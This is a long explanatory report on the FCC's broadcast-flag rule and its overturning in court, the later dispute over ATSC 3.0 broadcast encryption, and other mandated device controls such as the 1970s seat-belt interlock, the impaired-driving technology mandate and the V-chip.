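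DTCP raised a different concern about competition. Martin (2004), in *Statement of Commissioner Kevin J. Martin*, noted that it was the only publicly offered technology for protected outputs that permitted copying, so it was likely to become the main standard. But its licence required manufacturers to give up the right to enforce any of their own patents needed for DTCP. A company with such a patent would have to choose between enforcing it and making products for this market. Martin also thought TiVo should have had to add controls to keep programmes near the home.

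DTCP's owners argued that such patent terms were common in licences for video protection. The terms also stopped one licensee from demanding payment from all the others. DTCP's licensing body could refuse to let a protected programme pass to another company's system if it thought that system allowed too much redistribution. The FCC had taken control of the list from the studios and the 5C companies, but the 5C companies kept considerable influence through their contracts.

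### Whether the flag would have limited piracy

Critics questioned whether the rule was needed so soon. According to one estimate in the FCC's record, uploading a one-hour high-definition programme over an ordinary home connection could take up to four days. EFF said the TV programmes already online came from analog broadcasts or cable, not from digital broadcasts. The FCC accepted that high-definition piracy was not imminent but expected faster connections and better compression to make it practical. Its argument for acting early was strong in one respect, because a control that does not apply to old receivers becomes less effective with every unprotected receiver sold before the deadline.

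Existing receivers could continue to output flagged programmes without restriction. The FCC replied that there were still few enough of them for studios to tolerate, and that several manufacturers planned to add support for the flag before the deadline. Thomson expected adding it to cost very little if it could use existing technologies such as DTCP. But the old sets would remain in use for years, and anyone who wanted unprotected copies could keep one.

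The rule left a larger gap, known as the analog hole, because new receivers could send unprotected high-definition pictures through their analog outputs. The FCC answered that cable and satellite systems had the same weakness and that an industry group was looking for a remedy. This was a fair reply to the complaint that broadcasting would remain less secure than pay television, but it did not show that the flag would keep programmes off the internet.

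The MPAA said that hacking a receiver would disable the control in that receiver alone, and that it was still worth locking a door even though some burglars could pick the lock. The hack would affect only one receiver, but a single unprotected copy of a programme posted online could supply everyone. The most popular programmes, which the FCC particularly wanted to protect, were also the ones people were most likely to copy this way.

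The FCC's best evidence that an imperfect control might discourage enough casual copying to be worth having was the DVD. People could find software online to defeat its encryption, yet DVD sales and rentals earned a record $11.6 billion in 2002, more than the $9.3 billion that films took at the box office. However, the DVD also weakened the studios' warning that they would withdraw from free broadcasting, because they had continued to release films on DVD after the protection failed. Free broadcasts earned no money from disc sales, so the studios might have been less willing to accept leaks there, but the DVD example did not show that they would withdraw.

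The robustness standard was the problem for open-source receivers. A general-purpose computer can process a television signal in software, and a user who can edit that software can delete the instructions that respond to the flag, then give the altered version to people who can't program. A program that remains open to modification therefore seems unlikely to meet even the "ordinary user" standard. EFF asked the FCC to exempt software demodulators, but the FCC covered them and requested more comments on how the rule would affect open-source development. After the order, CDT still considered the use of protected programmes on computers and digital networks a critical unresolved issue.

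An exemption would have been a serious loophole, since anyone could have used the exempt software to make unprotected copies. But without one, the rule would probably have prevented hobbyists and small companies from distributing modifiable receivers, even to people who only wanted to watch or record television. The restriction would have burdened these lawful users, while pirates could still have made copies from the analog outputs.

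The case for accepting these costs depended largely on the studios' threat to withhold high-definition programmes. Broadcasters, sports leagues and the MPAA supported this argument in their comments, and Viacom explained that free copies online could reduce later sales of a programme abroad and to other channels. This was a plausible commercial reason, but the commenters stood to benefit from the rule, and the FCC relied mainly on their predictions. Mark Cuban, founder of the high-definition network HDNet, disagreed with them and joined the EFF's *Comments on the Final Report of the Broadcast Protection Discussion Group* (2002).

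Adelstein accepted that the threat was real but wanted a way to evaluate whether the flag kept valuable programmes on free television. The FCC did not set one up or require the studios to supply any high-definition programmes in return for the protection.

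## Why the court struck down the broadcast flag

Nine groups representing libraries and consumers challenged the flag rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. They included the American Library Association, EFF, Consumers Union and Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology and copyright policy. The groups argued that Congress had never given the FCC the power to make such a rule, that the rule conflicted with copyright law, and that the FCC had not justified it properly. The court agreed with the first argument, so it did not rule on the other two.

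### Whether the libraries could sue

A federal court can hear a case only if the person suing has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. An association can sue for its members if at least one of them has standing. The MPAA, which had joined the case to support the FCC, argued that no member of the groups suing had standing. The FCC told the court that it did not dispute the groups' standing, but federal judges must confirm standing even when the defendant doesn't contest it.

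The judges heard the case on 22 February 2005. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Television "Broadcast Flag" Regulations* (2005), they evidently already believed that the FCC had exceeded its powers. But on 15 March, in the D.C. Circuit's *Am. Library Ass'n v. FCC* (2005), they voted two to one to postpone that question and ask for more evidence of standing. Radio World's *The FCC's Broadcast Flag for DTV Is Under Siege* explained that the groups' members did not seem to face any more harm than the general public. An electronics manufacturer would have had an obvious injury, but none had joined the case.

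The groups responded with 13 affidavits, and one of them was enough. Peggy Hoon, a librarian at North Carolina State University, described how the library helped a language professor put short clips of a Univision talk show on a password-protected website for a Spanish course taught over the internet. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, and the rule would probably have prevented it.

The MPAA replied that manufacturers might eventually win approval for devices that allowed such uses, and that any harm in the meantime would result from the manufacturers' decisions, not the FCC's. Judge Harry Edwards, who wrote both 2005 opinions and later the 2020 ruling on in-car recorders, called this argument "specious". Unless the court overturned the rule, the library would probably have to stop posting clips.

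### The test for implied powers

The Communications Act of 1934 gives the FCC some specific powers, such as preventing stations from interfering with each other. The FCC also has ancillary jurisdiction, an implied power to regulate matters reasonably related to the duties Congress has expressly given it. The FCC relied entirely on this implied power to require the flag. The MPAA had also suggested using a 1996 law on digital television licences, but opponents pointed out that the law covered stations and the quality of their signals, and the FCC did not use it.

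The FCC has ancillary jurisdiction to issue a rule only if the rule's subject falls within the FCC's general authority over "interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio" and the rule is reasonably connected to one of the agency's assigned duties.

The Supreme Court had developed this test in three cases about cable television, which did not exist when Congress passed the 1934 Act. In 1968 it let the FCC regulate cable systems because they affected broadcasting, which Congress had told the FCC to regulate. In 1972 it upheld a rule requiring larger cable systems to produce some of their own programmes. Chief Justice Warren Burger cast the deciding vote but thought the rule strained "the outer limits" of the FCC's power. In 1979 the Court struck down a rule requiring cable systems to provide channels for outsiders, because Congress had barred the FCC from imposing that kind of duty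 on broadcasters.

All three cases were decided on the connection to the FCC's duties, and nobody doubted that a cable company communicates by wire. The flag rule failed the other condition because the court decided that the rule did not regulate communication.

In the D.C. Circuit's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, issued on 6 May 2005, Edwards wrote that the case depended on the "simple fact" that a receiver did not have to respond to the flag until the broadcast was complete. The rule left transmission and reception unchanged and controlled only what the receiver could do with the programme afterwards, when the receiver was no longer engaged in communication by wire or radio.

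### The FCC's best argument

The text of the Act gave the FCC some support. It defines radio communication to include both the transmission of signals and "all instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to it, including those for receipt. A television is clearly apparatus for receiving broadcasts, so the FCC concluded that its general authority covered televisions. It then tied the flag to its duties by arguing that the studios' threat to withhold programmes could slow the move to digital television that Congress wanted.

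Edwards answered that the definition covers apparatus only when it is "incidental to" a transmission, so the FCC has authority over the apparatus only while it is being used in one. If having a tuner put a machine under the FCC's authority at all times, the first condition of the test would hardly limit the agency. He quoted the Supreme Court's remark that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not grant sweeping powers through minor definitions.

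He found support in a 1972 case about the Sears Tower in Chicago. Residents complained that the unfinished skyscraper would cause ghost images on their televisions and wanted the FCC to stop construction if necessary. The FCC said it had no power to do so, and another appeals court agreed, because a building can affect communications without being part of them.

The MPAA had also helped to create one of the precedents against its position. In 2002 it persuaded the D.C. Circuit to strike down FCC rules on video description, a narration of on-screen action for blind viewers. The court held that the FCC's general authority to make broadcasting widely available did not let it regulate programme content. Edwards reasoned that the same general provisions also did not mention what receivers did after a broadcast had been received.

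The court's distinction between reception and later use is less clear than the opinion suggests. A receiver reads the flag from the incoming signal, and it can pass a live football match to another device while the station is still transmitting it. A more sympathetic court might have treated a receiver's response to the flag as part of reception. But the FCC did not offer a convincing limit on its theory. It argued for "broad authority" over equipment whenever the need arose, which would have covered many computers and other household devices.

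### What the FCC had told Congress

The FCC's past use of its powers further weakened its argument. The agency conceded in court that it had never before used ancillary jurisdiction to control receiving equipment after a transmission had ended. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy, who voted for the flag, had said she was concerned about whether the FCC had jurisdiction or should leave the matter to Congress. She hoped a court would review the rule before it took effect.

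Congress had also passed two laws giving the FCC limited powers over receivers, which would have been largely unnecessary if the agency already had general power to regulate them.

The All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962 dealt with ultra-high-frequency (UHF) television. Many sets could not receive UHF channels, so UHF stations struggled to find viewers, and manufacturers had little reason to add a tuner for stations that few people watched. The original bill would have let the FCC set minimum performance standards for all televisions. Critics thought this gave the agency too much control over design, and the House removed that provision, requiring only that sets be able to receive every channel.

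The FCC's chairman, Newton Minow, then wrote to the Senate that the agency "may be powerless" to stop manufacturers from selling sets that barely received UHF. The Senate responded by adding the word "adequately," so the final Act lets the FCC require sets to be "capable of adequately receiving" all television frequencies. In 1980, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC had exceeded even this authority when it tried to make manufacturers improve UHF reception beyond what existing technology could achieve.

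In 1982 Congress let the FCC set standards for how well home electronics resist radio interference. The committee report said this authority "is now necessary", which implied that the FCC did not already have it. The FCC argued that the law was meant to stop states from making their own rules. Edwards replied that the report mentioned that purpose only later, as an additional one.

The FCC answered that its earlier assurances applied only to the subjects of those laws. That is possible in principle, and Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. But Minow's letter is difficult to explain that way, because the chairman would have had no reason to worry about one adverb if the FCC already had an implied power over the design of receivers.

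### Rules that rested on a statute

The same court had upheld a different device mandate on 28 October 2003, a week before the FCC adopted the flag. In 2002 the FCC had ordered manufacturers to put digital tuners in new televisions, starting with larger screens. It found that too few sets could receive digital broadcasts and that this was delaying the switch to digital television. The Consumer Electronics Association, the manufacturers' trade group, had challenged the order.

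The tuner order was arguably a heavier burden than the flag, because it required additional hardware, while at least one manufacturer expected the flag to cost very little. But the FCC could point to the 1962 Act, which covers all the frequencies the agency allocates to television, not just UHF. Welborn quotes the court calling the Act an "unambiguous command" from Congress. A tuner also determines whether a set can receive a broadcast, so the order did not have the problem that led the court to strike down the flag.

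The court set another limit in January 2013, in *EchoStar Satellite v. FCC*. Cable companies and television makers had agreed in 2002 on standards for sets that could work without a cable box. Their agreement included "encoding rules", which limited the restrictions that providers could place on home copying, and a ban on shutting off particular outputs for particular programmes. The cable companies wanted the rules to apply to satellite companies too, so that these competitors would not have an advantage. The FCC adopted the package in 2003 over the objections of the satellite companies, which had not taken part in the negotiations.

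Courthouse News' *FCC Encoding Rules Sent Back to Drawing Board* reported that EchoStar, by then called Dish, said the rules kept it from making deals with studios to show new films. Satellite television is communication by radio, so the dispute was about whether the rules were connected closely enough to the FCC's duties. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote that Congress had directed the relevant law at cable systems alone, and that the FCC could not use its implied powers to extend it. The parts of the order depended on each other, so the court vacated all of it. Edwards agreed with the result but left open the possibility that the FCC could regulate satellite encoding if it showed a better connection to its duties.

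The encoding rules had protected viewers from some copy controls, whereas the flag would have imposed one. The limits on ancillary jurisdiction therefore help whoever is resisting the FCC, and don't consistently favour either consumers or copyright owners. *EchoStar* also shows that when an agency turns an industry compromise into law, a company left out of the negotiations can challenge the agency's power to bind it.

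### Deference before and after 2024

The FCC asked the court to defer to its reading of the Communications Act. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law it administered. Edwards refused because courts owed deference only if Congress had given the agency authority over the subject. He added that the FCC would have lost even under the ordinary *Chevron* test because its interpretation was unreasonable.

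His first reason became harder to defend in 2013, when the Supreme Court held in another FCC case that *Chevron* also applied to ambiguities about the extent of an agency's powers. For the next eleven years, the FCC would have had a better argument for deference than in 2005, though the argument would probably still have failed.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They can consider an agency's view, but they may not accept it simply because the text is ambiguous. If Congress has clearly left a choice to the agency, judges must still respect the agency's choice within the limits Congress set.

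*Loper Bright* would not have changed the result for the flag, because Edwards had not deferred to the FCC. It also does not undo the tuner ruling, since the Supreme Court said it was not reopening earlier decisions based on *Chevron*. It matters more for new mandates, because an agency that relies on old, general wording to require a new control can no longer count on courts to defer to its reading of the law. The Commerce Department could be in this position if it required location checks on chips without a new law.

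### What the court did not decide

Edwards objected that Congress had not delegated to the FCC the power to require a broadcast flag, which Congress could have fixed with a sentence or two of legislation. The court did not hold that a flag would be unlawful if Congress required it. Congress had imposed SCMS and the Macrovision requirement itself, so neither mandate depended on delegated power.

The court also did not decide whether the flag would have reduced piracy or justified the burden on viewers, or whether the rule conflicted with fair use or with the DMCA's provision on not requiring devices to respond to particular copy controls. Opponents could have raised those objections if the FCC had tried again with better authority, although an Act of Congress expressly requiring the flag would have resolved most of the objections based on other statutes.

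### Attempts to bring the flag back

The studios turned to Congress almost immediately. In June 2005 they looked for a senator to add the flag to an annual spending bill, but nobody offered the amendment in committee.

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 24 January 2006, printed as *Broadcast and Audio Flag* (2006). The committee's chairman, Ted Stevens of Alaska, said he was one of the legislators who had originally asked the FCC to act. He presented the question as whether to give the FCC the authority it lacked, but he was also worried about distance learning, which was important in a state as large as his. Distance learning was also the use that had given the libraries standing.

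Andrew Setos, an engineer at Fox who co-invented the flag, asked the committee to reinstate it. He predicted that broadcasters would "soon find it difficult or even impossible" to attract valuable programmes without it. In response to the argument that high-definition files were too large to share, he noted that Verizon's chief executive wanted to offer home connections of 100 megabits a second. At that speed, an hour-long episode of *24* would download in four and a half minutes.

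Setos was right about connection speeds, but the request had grown. The hearing at which he testified also covered a proposed flag for digital radio. The record companies wanted that flag, and it drew broadcasters, radio companies and electronics makers into another dispute. Senator Conrad Burns said that the industry should have reached its own solution and that government involvement always had unintended consequences.

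Later that year Stevens included authority for both flags in a large telecommunications bill. His committee approved the bill in June 2006, but it never reached a vote in the full Senate, mainly because senators disagreed about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. So the flag did not fail in a direct vote, although its supporters might have tried a separate bill if they had expected to win.

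The FCC left the text of the rule in its regulations for six years after the court overturned it. It deleted the text in August 2011, when it removed more than 80 obsolete media rules.

### Whether broadcasters withheld their programmes

The collapse of the rule tested the studios' main prediction. Viacom, which owned CBS, had made the most specific threat, telling the FCC in 2002 that CBS would broadcast nothing in high definition in the 2003–04 season unless the flag was in force by the summer of 2003. The FCC had not adopted the rule by then, but CBS continued to broadcast in high definition.

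The other major networks did the same after the court's decision. Full-power stations ended analog broadcasting in June 2009, and by then high definition was normal for prime-time drama and major sport on free television. People copied the programmes and shared them online in large numbers, as the studios had feared, but the networks did not withdraw.

Some valuable sport did move to pay television, such as *Monday Night Football*, which went from ABC to the cable channel ESPN in 2006. ESPN could pay for the rights with subscription fees as well as advertising, which explains the move better than piracy does. The league announced the deal in April 2005, when the flag rule was still due to take effect, and the same round of contracts moved its Sunday night games from ESPN to free broadcasts on NBC.

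This is fairly strong evidence that free television did not need the flag to keep high-definition programmes. It is weaker evidence about the cost of piracy, since the networks might have earned more with the flag. They also gained new income from selling and streaming their programmes online, which the studios could not have counted on in 2002.

### Encryption in the new broadcast standard

Broadcasters have since adopted encryption, the stronger control that the FCC rejected in 2003. At the 2006 hearing, Setos called encrypting digital broadcasts "simply unthinkable" because it would delay the transition and make existing sets useless. Much of that objection no longer applies under ATSC 3.0, a new transmission standard marketed as NextGen TV, because most existing televisions cannot receive it whether or not the station encrypts the signal.

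The FCC allowed stations to use the new standard voluntarily in 2017, as long as they also kept their main programmes available in the old one. The FCC's *Authorizing Permissive Use of the "Next Generation" Broadcast Television Standard* (2025) reports that stations had launched the new standard in more than 90 markets with over 70 per cent of the population. Manufacturers had sold about 14 million compatible sets by the end of 2024, in a country with about 125 million television households.

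The ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), a private body whose founders include ABC, CBS, Fox, NBCUniversal and Univision, runs the encryption programme. Stations that encrypt their signals use Widevine, a Google system that streaming services also use. A receiver can show an encrypted broadcast only if its maker has obtained the necessary keys and approvals.

| | Broadcast flag | ATSC 3.0 encryption |
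|---|---|---|
| Signal | Unencrypted, with an optional marker | Encrypted if the station chooses |
| Why a manufacturer complies | The FCC requires it | The receiver needs keys to show the programme |
| If a manufacturer refuses | It may not sell the receiver | It may sell the receiver, but encrypted channels will not work |
| Who approves the technology | The FCC | A3SA and its licensors |
| Who can review a refusal | The FCC and the courts | No public body has a set procedure |

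Encryption gives broadcasters the leverage that DVD licences gave the studios, so they no longer need the FCC to require a control.

SiliconDust's HDHomeRun was the first ATSC 3.0 receiver box on the market, in October 2020, and later the best-selling one on Amazon. It sends programmes over a home network to other devices. SiliconDust has not obtained permission to decrypt, so its customers lost channels as stations began to encrypt them.

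Pearl TV, a group of broadcasters that helped found A3SA, says SiliconDust's box uses a chip from a subsidiary of Huawei, a Chinese company that the FCC considers a security threat. It also says SiliconDust lacks a required Widevine licence. SiliconDust replies that its type of device does not need that licence, and that the requirement appeared seven months after it had certified several devices to play the programmes. The chip's origin could be a reasonable concern, but it has little to do with piracy. A private licensor can combine such concerns without explaining how much weight it gives each one.

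Thousands of viewers complained to the FCC about encryption. Consumer groups said that A3SA's licences expire after a fixed period, typically 10 or 30 years, so a working receiver could eventually lose access to encrypted channels. A3SA argues that encryption protects programmes from piracy and gives viewers security comparable to that of internet services. It says it applies the same policies to every manufacturer of a given type of device.

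### The FCC's authority over encryption

In October 2025 the FCC asked for comments on whether it should regulate broadcast encryption and what authority it had to do so. The question about authority is a direct result of the flag case, although the FCC's claim to authority is stronger here in some respects. A rule barring stations from encrypting their broadcasts would regulate the transmission itself, which is clearly communication by radio.

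The FCC also asked whether encrypted programmes still count as "broadcasting", which the Communications Act defines as communication "intended to be received by the public". In 1987 the FCC identified three signs that a service is not meant for the public: viewers need special equipment from the provider, the programmes are unusable without a decoder, or viewers have a private contract with the provider. ATSC 3.0 viewers sign no contract and pay no subscription, and many can buy a television with the decryption keys built in. But an encrypted channel is as unusable as a pay channel for anyone whose receiver lacks the keys.

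The National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade group, wants the FCC to require ATSC 3.0 tuners in all new televisions under the 1962 Act. It argues that manufacturers are waiting for demand, viewers are waiting for better programmes, and stations cannot offer those programmes until more people have receivers. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents manufacturers, says the market is working without a mandate. It found that sets with the new tuner cost $80 more on average, but it compared only six models.

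The tuner ruling gives the FCC a good precedent for requiring the new tuner. It is less clear whether a set "adequately" receives a channel it cannot decrypt. The FCC asked whether it should also require sets to display encrypted signals. Every television maker would then need A3SA's approval, which would make a private licence part of a device mandate. The FCC could argue that a viewer who sees a blank screen has not received the programme in any useful sense. Opponents could cite the 1980 decision, in which the court read the Act narrowly to stop the FCC from controlling how manufacturers design receivers. After *Loper Bright*, a court would have to choose between those readings without deferring to the FCC.

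Even a favourable ruling on decryption would not clearly let the FCC dictate what a set does with a programme after displaying it, because the 2005 decision remains an obstacle to such a rule. But A3SA's licences can limit that use by contract, and a manufacturer that had to decrypt would have little choice but to accept their terms.

The FCC (2025) set final comment deadlines of 20 January and 18 February 2026. In its January comments, the National Association of Broadcasters (2026) again asked for a fixed date to end the old standard, while Public Knowledge and OTI (2026) argued that the market was not ready. In a March letter published by Rep. Alford's office (2026), members of Congress urged the FCC to take the next steps. In September, *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies* (Winslow, 2026) still described an analysis of three possible policies: no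 required date, an early date or a later date.

Meanwhile, the argument over encryption had spread to emergency alerts. The broadcaster Weigel said the new standard threatened the alert system. A3SA blamed how two devices implemented the encryption, according to *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS* (Winslow, 2026).

SiliconDust then asked the FCC to have stations turn off encryption for a nationwide alert test on 17 November, the first in three years. NAB objected that this would defeat the purpose of an end-to-end test, Kurz (2026) reported in *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*. NAB had a point, since a test with encryption turned off would not show who could receive a real alert. But some people with working ATSC 3.0 receivers cannot see alerts on encrypted channels, which was SiliconDust's complaint.

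Three services turned off their encryption for the test, but most left it on, according to SiliconDust (*Silicondust*, Radio & Television Business Report, 2026). By late November 2026, the FCC had not adopted final rules on encryption or a new tuner requirement.

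## Mandated controls in cars, televisions, phones and telephone networks

Copyright owners wanted SCMS, the Macrovision requirement and the broadcast flag, and manufacturers and their customers bore most of the cost. Legislators and regulators have also required controls to make drivers wear seat belts, help parents block violent programmes, deter phone thieves and keep police wiretaps working. There is better evidence on some of these mandates than on the copyright ones, because researchers counted seat belt use, surveyed parents and collected theft reports.

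### The seat-belt interlock

American cars had seat belts by the late 1960s, but few people wore them. Before the 1972 models, about one occupant in five used an available lap belt and one in twenty a shoulder belt. These figures come from *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for cars. The survey also cites an estimate that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 road deaths in 1972.

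NHTSA preferred devices that protect people automatically, such as air bags. From January 1972 it let manufacturers install a warning light and buzzer instead, and nearly all of them did. Drivers silenced the buzzer by knotting the belt or buckling it behind the seat. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts that when air bags fell behind schedule, NHTSA required a stronger temporary measure. Cars built after 15 August 1973 had to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had used their belts.

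The requirement was part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, and manufacturers could not sell a new car that failed to meet it. According to The Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001), manufacturers could have installed automatic belts instead, but they chose interlocks.

A sensor in each front seat detected whether someone was sitting there. Before each start, that person had to pull out or buckle the belt after sitting down, so a belt knotted in advance no longer worked. The starter motor did not turn if the steps happened in the wrong order. A buzzer sounded if someone unfastened a belt during the trip.

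The Transportation Research Board found only one study that NHTSA had funded before issuing the rule, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars with no reminder, on about 50 per cent with either of two buzzer systems, and on 56 per cent with the interlock. The difference between the buzzers and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. This should have warned the agency that the systems might be less effective in privately owned cars, since people rarely disconnect equipment in a rental.

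Westefeld and Phillips sent observers to watch traffic in 19 cities. The table shows which seat belts, if any, front-seat occupants were wearing in the last two months of 1974.

| Cars | Lap and shoulder belts | Lap belt only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 models, with interlock | 41% | 10% | 49% |
| 1973 models, with light and buzzer | 5% | 23% | 72% |
| Models from before 1972 | 5% | 11% | 84% |

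Shoulder-belt use rose partly because 1974 models also had the shoulder belt permanently joined to the lap belt, so people could no longer easily wear one without the other. The share wearing any belt is a fairer measure of the interlock's effect, and it still rose substantially in a single model year, from 28 to 51 per cent.

Belt use in 1974 cars was already falling. In February 1974, 64 per cent of people in the front seats of these cars wore both belts, but by November the figure was 41 per cent. Use in 1973 cars stayed between 3 and 6 per cent, which makes it unlikely that people were simply losing interest in belts.

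Interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars explain much of the decline. A third said someone had disabled their car's interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13 per cent got around it on at least some trips, for example by buckling the belt behind their back, hooking it to the door handle or starting the engine before sitting down. Nineteen per cent reported a malfunction. Most often the car would not start even with the belts fastened, and about half of those drivers had not had the fault corrected. Fifty-nine per cent of all drivers had an unfavourable opinion of the interlock, as did 41 per cent of those who usually wore both belts.

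### How Congress banned the interlock

The House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement after the "volume and vehemence" of angry drivers' letters impressed members, according to Time's *SAFETY*. President Ford signed a law ending it on 27 October 1974, about 14 months after the rule took effect.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-492* (1974) repealed the seat-belt interlock rule and barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a way to meet a safety standard. The same ban applied to buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. The law also prohibited dealers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment, except interlocks and continuous buzzers. When Senator Thomas Eagleton asked whether federal rules made disconnection harder, as Chrysler had suggested, NHTSA replied that it had issued no rules on the subject.

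The House amendment would also have stopped the government from requiring air bags, a better safety device, although Time reported that few members seemed to realise this during the debate. The final law let NHTSA require air bags but gave Congress 60 days to reject any such rule. In the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), a file prepared for Ford's decision, the Transportation Department called this "the most favorable compromise that was attainable".

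The seat-belt interlock had a small lasting effect on belt use. Automotive Fleet reported a later survey in which 29.2 per cent of drivers of 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21.1 per cent of drivers of 1976 models, which never had the interlock. The reminder that replaced it, a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds, had almost no effect. In a study of rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 per cent of drivers with the reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of those without it.

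Belt use had reached 75 per cent nationally by the time the Transportation Research Board wrote its history. The Board gave most of the credit to state laws that fine people for not wearing belts and to publicised police campaigns. So laws against not wearing a belt eventually did more to raise belt use than the control in the car, although by then belts were better and the public had come to accept them.

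Congress relaxed its ban on seat belt interlocks in 2012. Under the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts*, NHTSA still may not require an interlock, but it may now accept one that a manufacturer chooses to install. General Motors then offered an interlock as an option on 2015 vehicles sold to fleets, according to Automotive Fleet's *Study finds gearshift interlocks bolster seat belt use*. It keeps the vehicle in park until the driver and front passenger buckle up. Employers, rather than drivers, usually buy fleet vehicles, and they have good reason to want their drivers belted.

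### The order to detect impaired drivers

In 2021 Congress again ordered a control that could stop a car from moving. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act told the Transportation Secretary to issue a rule by 15 November 2024 requiring "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles. Alcohol-impaired driving endangers other people much more than an unfastened belt does. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver over the usual legal alcohol limit, about 30 per cent of all road deaths.

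The Act specifies what the technology must do but not how to design it. The technology can monitor driving for signs of possible impairment, measure whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects either, it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". It must also work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car. A breathalyser the driver must blow into, such as those courts order for convicted drunk drivers, would not qualify.

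Equipment in the car would determine when to intervene. Opponents call this a "kill switch", but that definition doesn't require that the police or anyone else be able to stop the car remotely.

Congress made the order conditional on feasibility. Like any vehicle safety standard, the rule must be practicable, meet a need for safety and state its requirements objectively enough that a manufacturer can know in advance whether its car will pass. If the Secretary decides that no rule can meet these conditions yet, the deadline can move by up to three years, to November 2027, and NHTSA must explain the delay to Congress every year.

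NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) was a preliminary step, an advance notice asking the public for information. The agency received more than 3,000 distinct comments and missed the November deadline. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report sent to Congress that February, gives the reasons for the delay.

No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. A public-private programme has worked since 2008 on sensors that would do this from the driver's breath or touch, but they are not ready for cars sold to the public. Cameras that monitor the driver are becoming common, but most are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. NHTSA found one announcement of a camera system for detecting alcohol impairment in production vehicles.

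NHTSA also has trouble writing a test for the technology because the technology is not available. The agency has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production cars have breath or touch sensors, so it cannot study how the rest of the vehicle affects the reading. It also has to decide what a car should do if it detects impairment during a trip, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

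The most serious difficulty is that sober trips far outnumber impaired ones. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. A detector that was right 99.9 per cent of the time for sober and impaired drivers alike would catch nearly all of the impaired trips, but it would also interfere with about 227 million sober ones, so almost two out of three drivers it stopped would be sober. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different surveys. NHTSA gives a lower figure of "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, including missed drunk drivers, but doesn't show how it calculated this. NHTSA knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to 99.9 per cent accuracy.

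In the 1974 survey, one in five interlock owners had a malfunction, which gave drivers who might otherwise have tolerated the system a reason to disable it.

The mandate has survived attempts to stop it. On 22 January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to defund the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. pushes car kill switch plan* (2026). CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* reported that a separate repeal bill remained in committee. But NHTSA's February report gave no date for a rule. In late October, Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a column critical of the mandate, noted that the agency had not formally proposed one.

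NHTSA is often late with rules, which explains part of the delay. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 it had finished six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. But more staff would not produce a working sensor. Because of the feasibility conditions, NHTSA has not had to force an unreliable device on every driver, as it did in 1973, but the deadline has also passed with no control in place.

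### The V-chip

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required televisions to include a feature, known as the V-chip, that lets viewers block programmes by their rating. The V usually stands for violence. The requirement covers sets with screens of 13 inches or more that are made in the United States or shipped across state lines. The FCC wrote the technical rules in 1998, and every new set of that size had to comply from 1 January 2000.

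Congress gave the television industry a year to create a voluntary rating system that the FCC found acceptable. If the industry failed, the FCC would have an advisory committee recommend one. Congress did not rate programmes itself or order broadcasters to do so, which would have invited a First Amendment challenge. The networks, cable companies and studios produced a system based on film ratings, and after complaints from parents' groups most of them agreed to add letters for particular kinds of content.

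The age ratings run from TV-Y, for all children, to TV-MA, for adults. The added letters include V for violence, S for sexual content and L for coarse language. Analog broadcasts carried the rating as a short code in the vertical blanking interval, the same invisible part of the signal that Macrovision used. Digital broadcasts carry it in the accompanying data.

The V-chip blocks nothing until a parent sets a limit, such as TV-14 or only those TV-PG programmes marked V. The parent also sets a password. The television compares each programme's code with the limit and, if the programme exceeds it, blanks the picture and mutes the sound until someone enters the password.

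The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-policy research group, surveyed parents in 2001, 2004 and 2007. In 2001, 40 per cent had a television with a V-chip, but 53 per cent of those parents did not know it. About a third of those who did know had used it, or 7 per cent of all parents. That share rose to 15 per cent in 2004 and 16 per cent in 2007. By 2007 most families had bought a new set since the mandate took full effect, so lack of equipment no longer explained the low figure.

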